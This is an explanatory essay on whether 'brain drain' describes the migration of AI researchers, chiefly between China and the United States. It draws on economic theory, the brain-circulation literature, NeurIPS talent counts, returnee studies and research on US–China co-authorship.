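# How Well the Idea of Brain Drain Fits AI Talent

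## What brain drain and brain circulation mean

Brain drain occurs when the emigration of skilled people leaves their home country worse off. Newspapers first used the phrase in the 1960s for British scientists who moved to the United States, and economists soon extended it to doctors, engineers and academics from poorer countries. More recently, journalists and governments have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, especially Chinese researchers who work in the United States.

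The definition has two parts, skilled people leaving and their country being worse off for it, and only the first is easy to observe. A census can count the people who left, but it can't show what would have happened if they had never had the chance to leave. Many economists also use "brain drain" for any skilled emigration, harmful or not. *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development* (Docquier and Rapoport, 2012), a survey of four decades of research, uses the term this way, so it can discuss a "beneficial brain drain" without contradiction. In ordinary speech and in the AI debate, the term implies harm.

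### A British alarm

Worry about the loss of British scientists grew slowly through the 1950s. According to *The Royal Society and the 'brain drain'* (Gregory, Balmer and Godwin, 2009), it became a public argument in 1963, when the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report on the subject. Solly Zuckerman (1963) mentioned the report in a letter to J. C. Kendrew and put permanent emigration at only 140 PhDs, 60 of whom had gone to the United States.

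The press was less restrained. Time magazine quoted a London headline, "Another one down the brain drain", and counted 16 leading scientists who had announced within four days that they were leaving. It reported that Britain had lost 17% of its new science PhDs the previous year, and that about half of those who left had settled in the United States. American salaries were up to four times British ones, but the magazine gave more weight to the prestige, independence and laboratories that American scientists had.

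In the original brain drain, people moved from one rich country to another, and the alarm was about a small group whose colleagues thought they would be hard to replace. In both respects, it resembles the AI case more closely than most of the cases economists studied later, which were mainly in poor countries.

### Why economists expected harm

The first economists to study brain drain saw little to worry about. Grubel and Scott argued in 1966 that a worker in a competitive market earns what they add to national output. When one emigrates, the country loses that output but no longer pays the wage, so everyone else is as well off as before. Bhagwati and Rodriguez (1975), in *Welfare-theoretical analyses of the brain drain*, accepted this logic for a single emigrant but not for a large group. The wage equals what the last worker hired adds, and the others add more. If many leave at once, the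 people left behind lose the difference.

The more damaging objection was that pay often does not match contribution. *The brain drain, international integration of markets for professionals and unemployment* (Bhagwati and Hamada, 1973) models an economy in which the state subsidises education and wages do not fall when jobs are scarce. If the state has paid for a degree and the graduate leaves, taxpayers at home have financed a benefit that goes abroad, and the treasury loses the tax the graduate would have paid. Docquier and Rapoport add that a shortage of engineers or teachers lowers the output of everyone whose work depends on theirs.

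Bhagwati and Rodriguez report that making the emigrant or the destination country repay the cost of the degree would not be a sufficient remedy. The prospect of a foreign salary draws more people into training, and where graduates already cannot find work, the extra schooling is wasted. Professionals who stay also start to compare their pay with foreign pay and push for more, and the higher wages leave some of them without jobs.

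The economist Walter Adams asked Bhagwati why anyone should worry about doctors emigrating when he had seen doctors driving taxis in Manila. Bhagwati and Rodriguez answered that such a doctor was almost certainly waiting to qualify for a move to the United States. Without that prospect, they argued, he would eventually have given up the taxi and opened a practice in a smaller town.

### How the chance to leave can add to skills at home

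In the late 1990s, the main argument that skilled emigration can benefit the home country became that the prospect of a foreign salary encourages people to train. Mountford, and separately Stark, Helmenstein and Prskawetz, pointed out that not everyone who trains in the hope of leaving does leave. If those who stay can use their skills, the country may end up with more skilled people than if nobody could emigrate. This is a form of brain gain, the economists' term for a net benefit to a country from skilled migration.

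As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10 people in a country train when nobody can emigrate, and 20 train when emigration is possible.

| Toy example | People who train | People who leave | People who remain | Change from closed border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can emigrate | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| 30% of the trained leave | 20 | 6 | 14 | +4 |
| 50% of the trained leave | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
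| 60% of the trained leave | 20 | 12 | 8 | −2 |

*T₀* is the number of people who train when no one may emigrate, *T₁* is the number who train when they may, and *p* is the share of those trained who leave. The country gains trained people when *T₁*(1 − *p*) is larger than *T₀*, which means *p* is below 1 − *T₀*/*T₁*. If *T₀* is 10 and *T₁* is 20, the break-even point is 50%. If the chance to leave led only two more people to train, it would be about 17%. The same emigration rate can therefore leave one country with more trained people and another with fewer, depending on how much the chance to leave increases training.

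The toy example holds that response fixed at 20 people however many leave. Docquier and Rapoport let it vary. In their model *c* is the share of young people who train, and it rises with *p*, now the probability that a trained person emigrates. The skilled share of those who remain is (1 − *p*)*c* / (1 − *pc*), and a small increase in *p* raises that share only if

(1 − *p*) × d*c*/d*p* > *c*(1 − *c*).

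The left side is the extra training, counting only people who stay. The right side is the dilution from departures. As *p* approaches 1, the left side falls toward zero, so a country that loses nearly all its graduates cannot gain overall. A gain also requires foreign wages to be high enough above domestic ones to tempt people into training, and the country must not be so poor that families cannot pay for it.

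Estimates across developing countries roughly fit this picture. In the simulations that Docquier and Rapoport review, the countries that gained typically had a highly educated share of under 5% and lost less than 20% of that group. More countries lost than gained, although China and India both made modest gains. These results came from comparing countries, and Docquier and Rapoport concede that such comparisons always leave room for dispute about cause and effect.

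*Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews newer studies of sudden changes in visa rules, which come closer to an experiment than earlier evidence did. When the United States admitted more Filipino nurses in the early 2000s, the Philippines licensed nine new nurses for each one who moved abroad. When the United States relaxed its cap on skilled-worker visas, more Indians learned computer science. A 10% rise in what Indians earned in the United States raised IT employment in India by 5.8%.

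This is good evidence that brain gain happens, but much weaker evidence about scientists at the frontier of a field. The Philippine result depended on private colleges that could open nursing programmes quickly, and Batista and colleagues warn that the net effect may vary with the kind of skill that leaves. More talented people are also much more likely to emigrate. Kerr (2025), in *Global Talent and Economic Success*, reports that 5.4% of college-educated workers live outside their home countries, and that inventors migrate at twice the rate of college-educated workers and Nobel Prize winners at six times that of college-educated workers.

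### Saxenian's brain circulation

This kind of brain gain works through people who never leave, but AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies at the University of California, Berkeley, focused on those who had left. *Brain Circulation* (Saxenian, 2002) argued that, in some parts of the world, the old one-way loss was giving way to a movement of people, skills and contacts in both directions.

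Her example of a returnee, someone who studies or works abroad and then moves back, is Miin Wu. Wu left Taiwan in the early 1970s, earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1976 and saw little use for it at home. He spent more than a decade at Silicon Valley chip companies, including Intel. In 1989, when Taiwan's economy had much improved, he returned and founded Macronix, which became one of the island's largest semiconductor makers. The company kept a design centre in Silicon Valley, and Wu continued to recruit senior managers there. On this account, Wu's years abroad were more like training than a loss for Taiwan.

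Saxenian's argument did not depend on immigrants returning home. Mahesh Veerina, an Indian founder in Silicon Valley, hired programmers in Hyderabad at a quarter of the Silicon Valley rate. He then used a Taiwanese investment fund to find three manufacturers for his company's routers in under three months. A similar deal with an American firm had taken nine months. Engineers like Veerina had the language skills and contacts to make such arrangements work, and ethnic professional associations in the Valley helped them find investors and partners. Saxenian concluded that Americans should stop treating one side's gain from immigration as the other's loss.

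Her numbers come from a web survey in the early summer of 2001. For *Local and Global Networks of Immigrant Professionals in Silicon Valley*, Saxenian, Motoyama and Quan sent 10,837 invitations through 17 immigrant professional associations and received 2,273 replies (21%). Of the foreign-born respondents, 82% shared information about technology with colleagues in their native countries, though only 28% did so regularly. Half travelled home on business at least once a year, 40% had helped to arrange contracts there, and 18% had invested their own money in start-ups or venture funds there. Half of the foreign-born founders ran some part of their business in their country of birth.

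These figures overstate the ties of the average immigrant engineer, as Saxenian and colleagues acknowledge. The associations covered at most about a third of the area's Chinese and Indian professionals, and the lists favoured the most active. One difference between the groups matters for the AI debate. Mainland Chinese respondents, who had arrived more recently, had weaker business links with home than the others. Of these respondents, 15% had advised companies at home, compared with 24% of Taiwanese and 34% of Indians.

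Saxenian applied the brain circulation model more cautiously than the publicity for her survey did. In a 2002 press release, *Silicon Valley's Skilled Immigrants Becoming Agents Of Global Economic Change, Survey Finds*, the Public Policy Institute of California announced that the brain drain from India and China had "evolved into" brain circulation. At the end of the survey report, Saxenian and colleagues wrote that Taiwan had seen a true reversal, with large numbers of engineers going home. For India and China, they expected circulation to grow but the brain drain to continue, because poverty and uncertain politics would keep pushing people out while American universities and firms kept attracting them. Whether engineers returned would depend mostly on roads and power in India, the legal system in China, and bureaucracy in both. Existing links ran to a handful of cities such as Bangalore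 and Shanghai.

### How the phrase reached AI

*China's path to AI domination has a problem: brain drain*, a 2019 article in MIT Technology Review, drew on work by Joy Dantong Ma of MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studied China's economy. Ma had traced researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference, and found that roughly three-quarters of those with Chinese undergraduate degrees worked outside China, most of them in the United States. The magazine called talent the most important input to a country's AI industry, ahead of data, capital and hardware, and inferred that China's investments might not be enough to build lasting leadership.

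That share is much higher than any in the older literature on China. Docquier and Rapoport's tables put only 3.8% of Chinese graduates abroad in 2000, which is why China could show a modest gain from emigration. The claim about AI concerns a tiny and highly selected group, and a country can gain from the emigration of graduates in general while losing from the emigration of its best researchers. Still, a count of people abroad establishes only the movement, which is the first part of the definition, and the harm needs separate evidence.

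Ma did not draw the headline's conclusion. "Because of the AI race mentality, people see this as a zero-sum game," she told MIT Technology Review, and she called that unfortunate. She described Chinese researchers who earn a doctorate in the United States, start their careers in China and later return to America, writing papers with colleagues in both countries. She was describing brain circulation, though she did not use the term, and she thought more of it would benefit both countries.

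"AI brain drain" has a second meaning: the movement of researchers from universities to companies, whether or not they change countries. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) discusses this movement and cites Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. A professor who leaves Stanford for a company down the road is a loss to academic research but not to the United States. Evidence for one kind of brain drain is therefore not evidence for the other, even though the two involve some of the same people.

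### What the analogy needs

The claim that China suffers a brain drain in AI, and that the United States benefits at China's expense, depends on three premises.

1. **A researcher who leaves is lost to the country of origin.** The early theory took this for granted. Bhagwati and Rodriguez remarked in 1975 that skilled migrants were already moving to and fro, and that none of the models they reviewed allowed anyone to come back.
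2. **Knowledge stays where the researcher works.** If colleagues at home can learn just as much from someone in California as from someone in Beijing, much of the supposed loss to co-workers disappears. Grubel and Scott were already arguing in 1966 that emigrants add to a stock of knowledge on which every country can draw.
3. **What the destination gains, the origin loses.** Bhagwati and Hamada did not need this one. Their case was that emigration harms the people left behind, whatever it does for the country that receives the emigrants. The idea of an AI race between two rivals adds the claim that one side's gain is itself the other side's loss.

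## Whether AI researchers who leave are lost to their home country

When MIT Technology Review wrote about China's brain drain in 2019, roughly three-quarters of elite AI researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees worked abroad. By 2025, fewer than a third did. The newer figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who took over the talent tracker that MacroPolo had run until it closed in 2025.

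Ma and Yang drew their sample from the 25,677 people who wrote the 5,823 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They traced about 40% of them. The exact number, 10,280, comes from 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article Ma wrote for the Washington Post. The career histories come from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit their papers and enter their own degrees and jobs (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang kept only people whose history ran from first degree to current employer. They defined a researcher's country of origin as the country of the undergraduate degree, so someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Michigan counts as American.

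### A net loss and the largest workforce

China had a net loss of 1,729 researchers and the United States a net gain of 2,145, counting the researchers who work in each country minus those who took their first degree there. Yet 41% of the sample works in China and only 34% in the United States. China produces so many researchers that it can lose nearly a third of them and still employ more than any other country.

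The calculation in the table uses the reported percentages, with the more exact workplace shares (40.6% and 34.2%) taken from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. All head counts except those in the last row are approximate.

| Researchers in the 2025 sample | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 5,900 (57%) | 1,370 (13%) |
| Of these, work there now | 4,070 (69%) | 1,220 (89%) |
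| Of these, work in another country | 1,830 | 150 |
| Came from another country to work there | 100 | 2,300 |
| Total working there | 4,170 (41%) | 3,520 (34%) |
| Net gain or loss | −1,729 | +2,145 |

Only about 2% of the researchers working in China earned their first degree in another country, compared with about 65% in the United States. Foreigners therefore contribute almost nothing to China's lead, although the government has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative grants, as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes.

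The lead is also new. In 2022, 46% of the researchers had Chinese first degrees and 57% of that group worked in China, so the group working in China made up about 26% of the whole sample (46% × 57%). By 2025 that share had risen to about 39% (57% × 69%). Training and retention each account for roughly half of the rise. If China had trained more researchers but kept the same proportion of them, its share would have risen by about 6 points. If it had only kept a higher proportion, the rise would have been about 5.5 points. The remaining point or so comes from keeping a higher proportion of a larger group.

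Researchers of Chinese origin who work abroad made up about 20% of the sample in 2022 and 18% in 2025. The conference accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025, so their number has probably grown, even though China is keeping a larger proportion of its researchers.

Whether China is worse off for the 31% now abroad depends on how many researchers would have reached this level without the chance to leave. By the break-even rule from the toy example in the first section, China still gains if that chance raised the number of such researchers by at least 45%. A count of conference authors can't show whether it did.

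The Carnegie Endowment figure that journalists have most often misread is the ratio of researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States to researchers of American origin working in China, which is 30 to 1. In 2022 it was 46 to 1. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) presented the ratio as a count of moves, with one researcher making "the reverse move" for every 30 Chinese researchers in America. But someone who arrived in California for a doctorate in 2009 and never left counts the same as someone who arrived last year. The ratio also leaves out returnees, so it does not show how often people come back. A Tsinghua graduate who spends ten years in the United States and then goes home is a person of Chinese origin working in China, and so is on neither side of the ratio.

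### How far to trust a count of NeurIPS authors

Researchers whose employers keep their best methods secret may never publish at NeurIPS, and those who don't are missing from the data wherever they live. Peking University now ranks first among institutions, a position Google held in 2022. Chinese universities have grown stronger, but some of that change could come from companies publishing less, and the ranking doesn't show how much.

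Estimates of how many leading AI researchers in the United States come from China vary widely with the group counted. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, while a leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Labs came from China. The corresponding share among NeurIPS authors at American institutions was 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and has since risen by four points.

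Ma and Yang's sample leaves out the 60% of authors they couldn't trace, so if Chinese authors fill in their OpenReview pages more completely than others, the count overstates China's share. That may partly explain why The Economist, in a separate count cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, found that half of the researchers at the 2025 conference began their careers in China, rather than 57%. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so some of the change since then could be sampling error. The count also gives every author equal weight, whether they lead a laboratory or have just started a doctorate.

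This is unlikely to reverse the trend, since The Economist's count also rose steeply, from 29% in 2019. But it does mean that differences of a few points between countries or years deserve little weight.

### People who stayed in America and people who went home

Finding out whether emigrants return requires following the same people over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited a MacroPolo sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of the 100 who had Chinese undergraduate degrees and were doing research at American institutions at the time, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

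Those six years included visa delays, the pandemic and a series of indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which failed. Sheehan told KrASIA that America's success in keeping these people was "honestly quite surprising". Of the 87, 41 work for companies and 40 are professors.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reconstructs the careers of authors on the Chinese company DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers. Zegart and Johnston's 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions.

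Both results can be true of the same population, because a study that starts from a Chinese company's author list will find mostly people who live in China. Suppose that DeepSeek had hired all ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's returnees. A study of DeepSeek's authors would then find that all ten had gone to America and come home, a return rate of 100%. It would miss the 87 who stayed in America, since they would not be on DeepSeek's author list.

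Sheehan and Zhuang's sample has the opposite bias. It starts with people who were in the United States in 2019, so it leaves out everyone who had already gone home. It also offers little evidence about younger researchers. In the full 2019 sample, 56% of authors with Chinese first degrees studied or worked at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more of the next generation are not coming to the United States. If they are right, America's share of China's talent could shrink even if nearly everyone who arrives stays.

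Zegart and Johnston's description of their returnees as a "one-way knowledge transfer" from the United States to China sounds too dramatic given their own data. Of the 49 authors in the first study who had ever had an American affiliation, 31 had it for just one year. Many of these were probably visitors or exchange students who had never emigrated in the ordinary sense. Nine had stayed five years or longer, and only three of them were still in the United States.

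The share of researchers who never left China may be higher than 53.5%, because OpenAlex probably sometimes merged the records of different people who share a name. Such errors would make careers look more international than they were. The first study lists DeepSeek authors whose current employers include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely places to find people who build language models.

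Most of DeepSeek's authors never left China, so the question of loss doesn't apply to them. The 69% retention rate in the Carnegie Endowment data also counts both people who stayed and people who came back, so it can't be read as a return rate. Udesky (2026) reports in *The number of China’s elite scientists who have been trained abroad* that most elite researchers in China had spent their whole careers there, according to a study of all fields. China's improvement probably owes more to people who never left than to people who returned.

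More emigrants appear to be going home, though the evidence is not specific to AI. More than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes thousands of researchers leaving. For AI, Sheehan and Zhuang's 87% is the best available number, but it is based on only 100 people, and the data end in 2025.

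### What returnees bring

Ten returnees out of 100 could still matter a lot if each improves the work of the people around them. Tian (2016), in *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress*, argues that they can, because much scientific know-how is too hard or impossible to write down and has to be passed on by people who move.

Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou tested this on Chinese science. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), a brief from Stanford SCCEI, a centre that studies China's economy, summarises their working paper. The researchers collected more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in highly selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, along with some general science journals. They guessed each author's ethnicity from the name and counted ethnically Chinese scientists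 as returnees if their affiliation changed from an overseas institution to one in China. Annual returns rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

Any scientist might benefit from working with well-connected colleagues, so Ru and colleagues looked at scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors before they first wrote a paper with a returnee. These scientists' own citation-based quality scores rose by about 8% in the year of that paper, and the gain was about 15% three years later. This is fairly strong evidence that returnees add something beyond ordinary international collaboration, but it is not proof, because returnees may choose local partners who are already improving.

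Ru and colleagues also looked at scientists who had never written a paper with a returnee or with anyone abroad. At a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a rise of about 17% in the quality of these scientists' work. A single new colleague seems unlikely to have this much effect on people who don't work with them. A university that recruits from overseas is often buying equipment and hiring other good people at the same time. Ru and colleagues controlled for how strong each institution already was, but that would not fully account for rapid improvement.

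The study does not cover AI, and its results vary too much between fields to apply directly to it. The gains came mostly in chemistry and physics, with weaker or no comparable effects in the life sciences. Chemists who returned home went on to outperform similar colleagues who had stayed in the United States, but life scientists who returned fell behind theirs, and AI could resemble either field.

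### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin is one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. He finished his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author on widely cited papers with some of the field's best-known researchers. After returning to China, he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. By the end of 2025, the company had raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models were among the best that anyone could download.

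Whether Yang counts as a loss to China depends on when the count is made. He was a loss in the 2019 sample, but any count made after his return would include him among the researchers China has retained, and the retention rate would not distinguish him from those who never left. His career resembles that of Miin Wu, the Taiwanese chip founder Saxenian describes, who also went home once there was an industry to join, though Yang needed far less time abroad.

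Sheehan and Zhuang found that the ten returnees were unusually influential as a group. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at Chinese technology giants and five became professors at top universities. Among the 87 who stayed in America, three founded companies. The samples are tiny, and people may well go home because they are offered a chance to lead. Still, a country that gets back a tenth of its emigrants could recover much more than a tenth of what it lost.

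The United States did not necessarily lose as much as China gained. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, complain that commentators on famous returnees dwell on why they left and rarely ask how serious the loss is. They suspect the loss is smaller than many people assume. In Yang's case, American start-ups now build products on Kimi.

Other researchers leave after doing their best-known work at home. Kaiming He, also a Tsinghua graduate, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues wrote the paper on residual networks, a way of training very deep neural networks. According to 凤凰网, it became the most cited research paper of the century. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, so a head count would record him as a loss to China even though he did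 the work that made him famous there.

### Ties without return

Most emigrants do not go home, so the first premise depends heavily on what they contribute from abroad. There is little evidence on this for AI. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that companies such as Apple and Google have continued to write papers with Chinese organisations, but joint papers between organisations do not show what individual emigrants do. None of these AI studies covers the questions in Saxenian's 2001 survey, such as how often people advise companies at home or invest in them.

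The ties may have become harder to maintain. Regular business trips home were common among Saxenian's respondents, but many Chinese AI researchers in the United States now say they are wary of leaving in case officials refuse to let them back in. An engineer who is afraid to visit Beijing can still send emails, but can't easily spend a month in a laboratory there.

There is more data for India, though it covers every field of research. Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025) reconstructed careers from OpenAlex in *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* and found that 28% of those who started in India had moved abroad at least once. More than 73% of those who moved had not come back. Some left only recently and may still return, so the final figure could be lower.

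The returnees kept their foreign contacts. Among researchers who never left India, 52% of co-authors worked outside the country. For returnees, the share stayed 32 to 40 percentage points higher over the long term. Siraj and colleagues compared people at the same career stage with similar earlier records, which makes it less likely that the returnees were better researchers to begin with. People who already had friends abroad may still have been more likely to leave.

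This is good evidence that returnees connect India to the rest of the world. It does not show that the much larger number who settled abroad remain connected to India, because the measure counts only co-authors outside India, so an Indian physicist in Texas who has no contact with anyone in India would score very highly.

### Whether there is a job to come back to

The strongest objection to relying on circulation is that people return only when there is good work for them at home. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma gives China's "formidable" AI industry as one reason its researchers now stay. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, China had few places to do frontier research. If the objection is right, circulation mostly helps countries that have already built an industry.

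India is the obvious test because it has excellent technical universities and a large, successful diaspora. ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India* reported, using MacroPolo's data, that almost none of those researchers worked in India in 2019. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found some improvement by 2022, when one-fifth of Indian AI researchers stayed. But if four-fifths leave, the chance to emigrate would have to lead five times as many people to train as researchers for India to have as many at home as it would without emigration.

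If emigrants' contacts and the lure of foreign salaries were enough to build a strong AI research base at home, India should have been one of the first places to show it, but this does not seem to be happening. India's share of top AI talent fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and no Indian institution made the Carnegie Endowment ranking in either year. Part of the fall is due to China's share rising by 11 points, which meant that the combined share of other countries had to shrink. India could even have more authors than before, because the conference used to measure these shares had twice as many papers in 2025.

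South Korea has done much better with a far smaller population. It keeps 77% of its AI researchers, a higher share than China, and its science university KAIST now ranks third in the world, behind Peking and Tsinghua.

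## How AI knowledge crosses borders when researchers do not

The second premise of the brain drain analogy is that knowledge stays where the researcher works. India would lose less from emigration if what its researchers learned in California reached Bangalore without them. Whether the premise is right depends on the kind of knowledge.

Codified knowledge is written down in papers, code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone can copy it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who work together. In AI, the formula for a training method is codified, while a sense of which changes to a large training run are worth testing is mostly tacit.

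In a classic 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins described British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser from Canada. None of them got one working from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Software should be easier to copy than lasers, since a program that runs in Beijing will usually run in Boston, but the person who copies it may still not know how to write a new one.

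### ResNet

Kaiming He wrote the residual networks (ResNet) paper with Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, his colleagues at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. The paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), addressed a problem in training neural networks, which pass data through a series of layers. More layers should let a network learn more, but beyond a certain depth networks got worse, even on the images used to train them. In one of the paper's tests, a network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

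The four researchers changed what each block of layers has to learn. If *x* is the input to a block and *F*(*x*) is what its layers compute, an ordinary block outputs *F*(*x*), while a residual block outputs *F*(*x*) + *x*. When a block should pass its input through unchanged, its layers only have to learn to output zero, which is much easier than learning to reproduce the input. With this change, they trained a network of 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet contest, then the main competition in image recognition.

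Kaiming He and his coauthors released their trained models, so others could start from their results. Without having to hire him, DeepMind in London used residual blocks in its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and researchers at Google built the same shortcut connections into the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

Kaiming He moved to Facebook in California in 2016. His ResNet co-authors stayed in China, where Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined the AI company Megvii and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, which makes self-driving software. Researchers in China lost daily contact with He, and students there lost the chance to train under him, but ResNet remained as available to them as to anyone else.

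ResNet is an unusually favourable example for the view that knowledge travels freely, because its central idea fits on one line and anyone with a standard set of images could check that it worked. Much of the knowledge needed to build a frontier language model today, such as how to choose training data or keep thousands of chips running for months, is harder to put in a paper.

### What companies no longer publish

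Academic AI research seems to have become more open since ResNet. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that papers from five AI conferences moved toward open practices, such as sharing code and data, between 2014 and 2024. More of the literature now comes from China, too. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI publications in 2025 at 36% and America's at 12%. An American researcher who ignored work from China would miss about a third of that year's papers, though these counts don't measure the papers' importance.

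The companies that train the largest models have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish on generative AI and was holding some papers back for six months. These examples cover only two companies, so they don't show how much the whole industry publishes. Even an accurate count of papers could mislead, because a company can publish as many as before but leave out the most useful details.

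Readers also need enough computing power to use what a paper describes. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a small number of firms and elite institutions control access to frontier models and the chips that run them. A university without that access may learn little from even a full description of a frontier training run.

For this kind of research, the second premise is closer to the truth than it was in 2015, though the barrier is around the company rather than the country. An unpublished method at OpenAI is as hidden from Stanford as it is from Tsinghua. Stanford might still have an advantage because people change jobs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, argue that AI workers carry tacit knowledge from one employer to the next. They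 used employment records from 2010 to 2022 to map moves between firms, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in a firm's centrality in this network was associated with about 2.3% more enterprise value the following year, after allowing for the size of its AI workforce.

A company's value is a very indirect measure of what its staff know. The map also includes only moves between firms based in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia), so it doesn't show how knowledge crosses borders. But if knowledge spreads mainly through job changes, other laboratories in San Francisco will probably learn a local laboratory's secret before those in Beijing do, and an emigrant working in San Francisco will learn things that colleagues at home can't.

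### What emigrants do with their old colleagues

Co-authors can share some of what a finished paper leaves out, such as failed experiments. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of joint work between the two countries. It covers 5.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2021 and about 363,000 AI scientists, meaning people with at least three papers, most of them on AI.

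The United States and China were each other's largest source of incoming AI scientists. AlShebli and colleagues compared scientists who had moved with scientists in the same country who had not, matching them on career length, output and citations. The table shows the percentage of each group's papers that had a co-author in the country the movers had left.

| Direction of move | Movers | Similar scientists who had not moved | Movers just after the move | Movers a decade later |
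|---|---|---|---|---|
| China to United States | 42% | 1.5% | 45% | 51% |
| United States to China | 54% | 2.8% | 57% | 36% |

The most surprising number is the 51%. Ten years after moving to America, scientists were writing a larger share of their papers with colleagues in China, even though contacts would be expected to fade with distance, as they did for people who moved to China.

The typical emigrant probably has weaker ties than the emigrants in the study. It includes only people who had published before they moved, so they often had co-authors to keep. It leaves out anyone who went to America straight after a Chinese undergraduate degree and published their first paper there.

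In the abstract of a 2023 preprint, AlShebli and colleagues called these movements "a notable brain drain in both directions". In the published version, they used "bidirectional talent migration" instead, a phrase that fits the findings better. If brain drain implies harm, a drain in both directions would leave both countries worse off, but they argue that both benefit.

### Whether joint papers are better because they are joint

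AlShebli and colleagues assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the laboratory, and counted its citations over the first two years. They matched joint papers with others from the same year that had the same last-author institution and team size. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than their matches throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no advantage in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years.

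This advantage could arise because stronger researchers are more likely to work abroad or attract foreign partners. AlShebli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among papers with the same last author, and it remained. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at five top AI conferences. Reviewers there cannot see the authors' names, so famous co-authors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

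The preprint tests another explanation, that working across a dozen time zones is so difficult that only the most promising projects survive. If so, papers written jointly by Canadians and South Koreans, who face a similar time difference, should also do unusually well, but AlShebli and colleagues found no evidence that they did.

None of this establishes cause. A professor with one excellent idea and one ordinary idea may take the excellent one to a talented friend in Beijing, and in a comparison of that professor's own papers, the better idea would look like an effect of the friend's location. Matching on the last author also doesn't control for the other authors' ability. The Canadian result counts against one kind of selection but not this one. Collaboration probably helps, because the results hold up under several checks, but the measured advantage likely overstates how much an average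 pair of researchers would gain by working together. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the secrecy that followed.

### How much the two countries still write together

Researchers in the United States and China write many AI papers together, but these are a small share of what the two countries produce. According to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used Georgetown University data, they wrote more than 46,000 together in a decade, more than any other pair of nations. WIRED found that only 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025, or about 3%, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions.

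The United States and China publish so much that they would share many papers even if countries chose partners at random. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) estimates how many, given how much each country collaborates overall. The actual number of US–China papers grew between 2000 and 2021 but fell further and further behind that estimate. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern, so their researchers also drew on each other's published work less than the volume of papers would predict.

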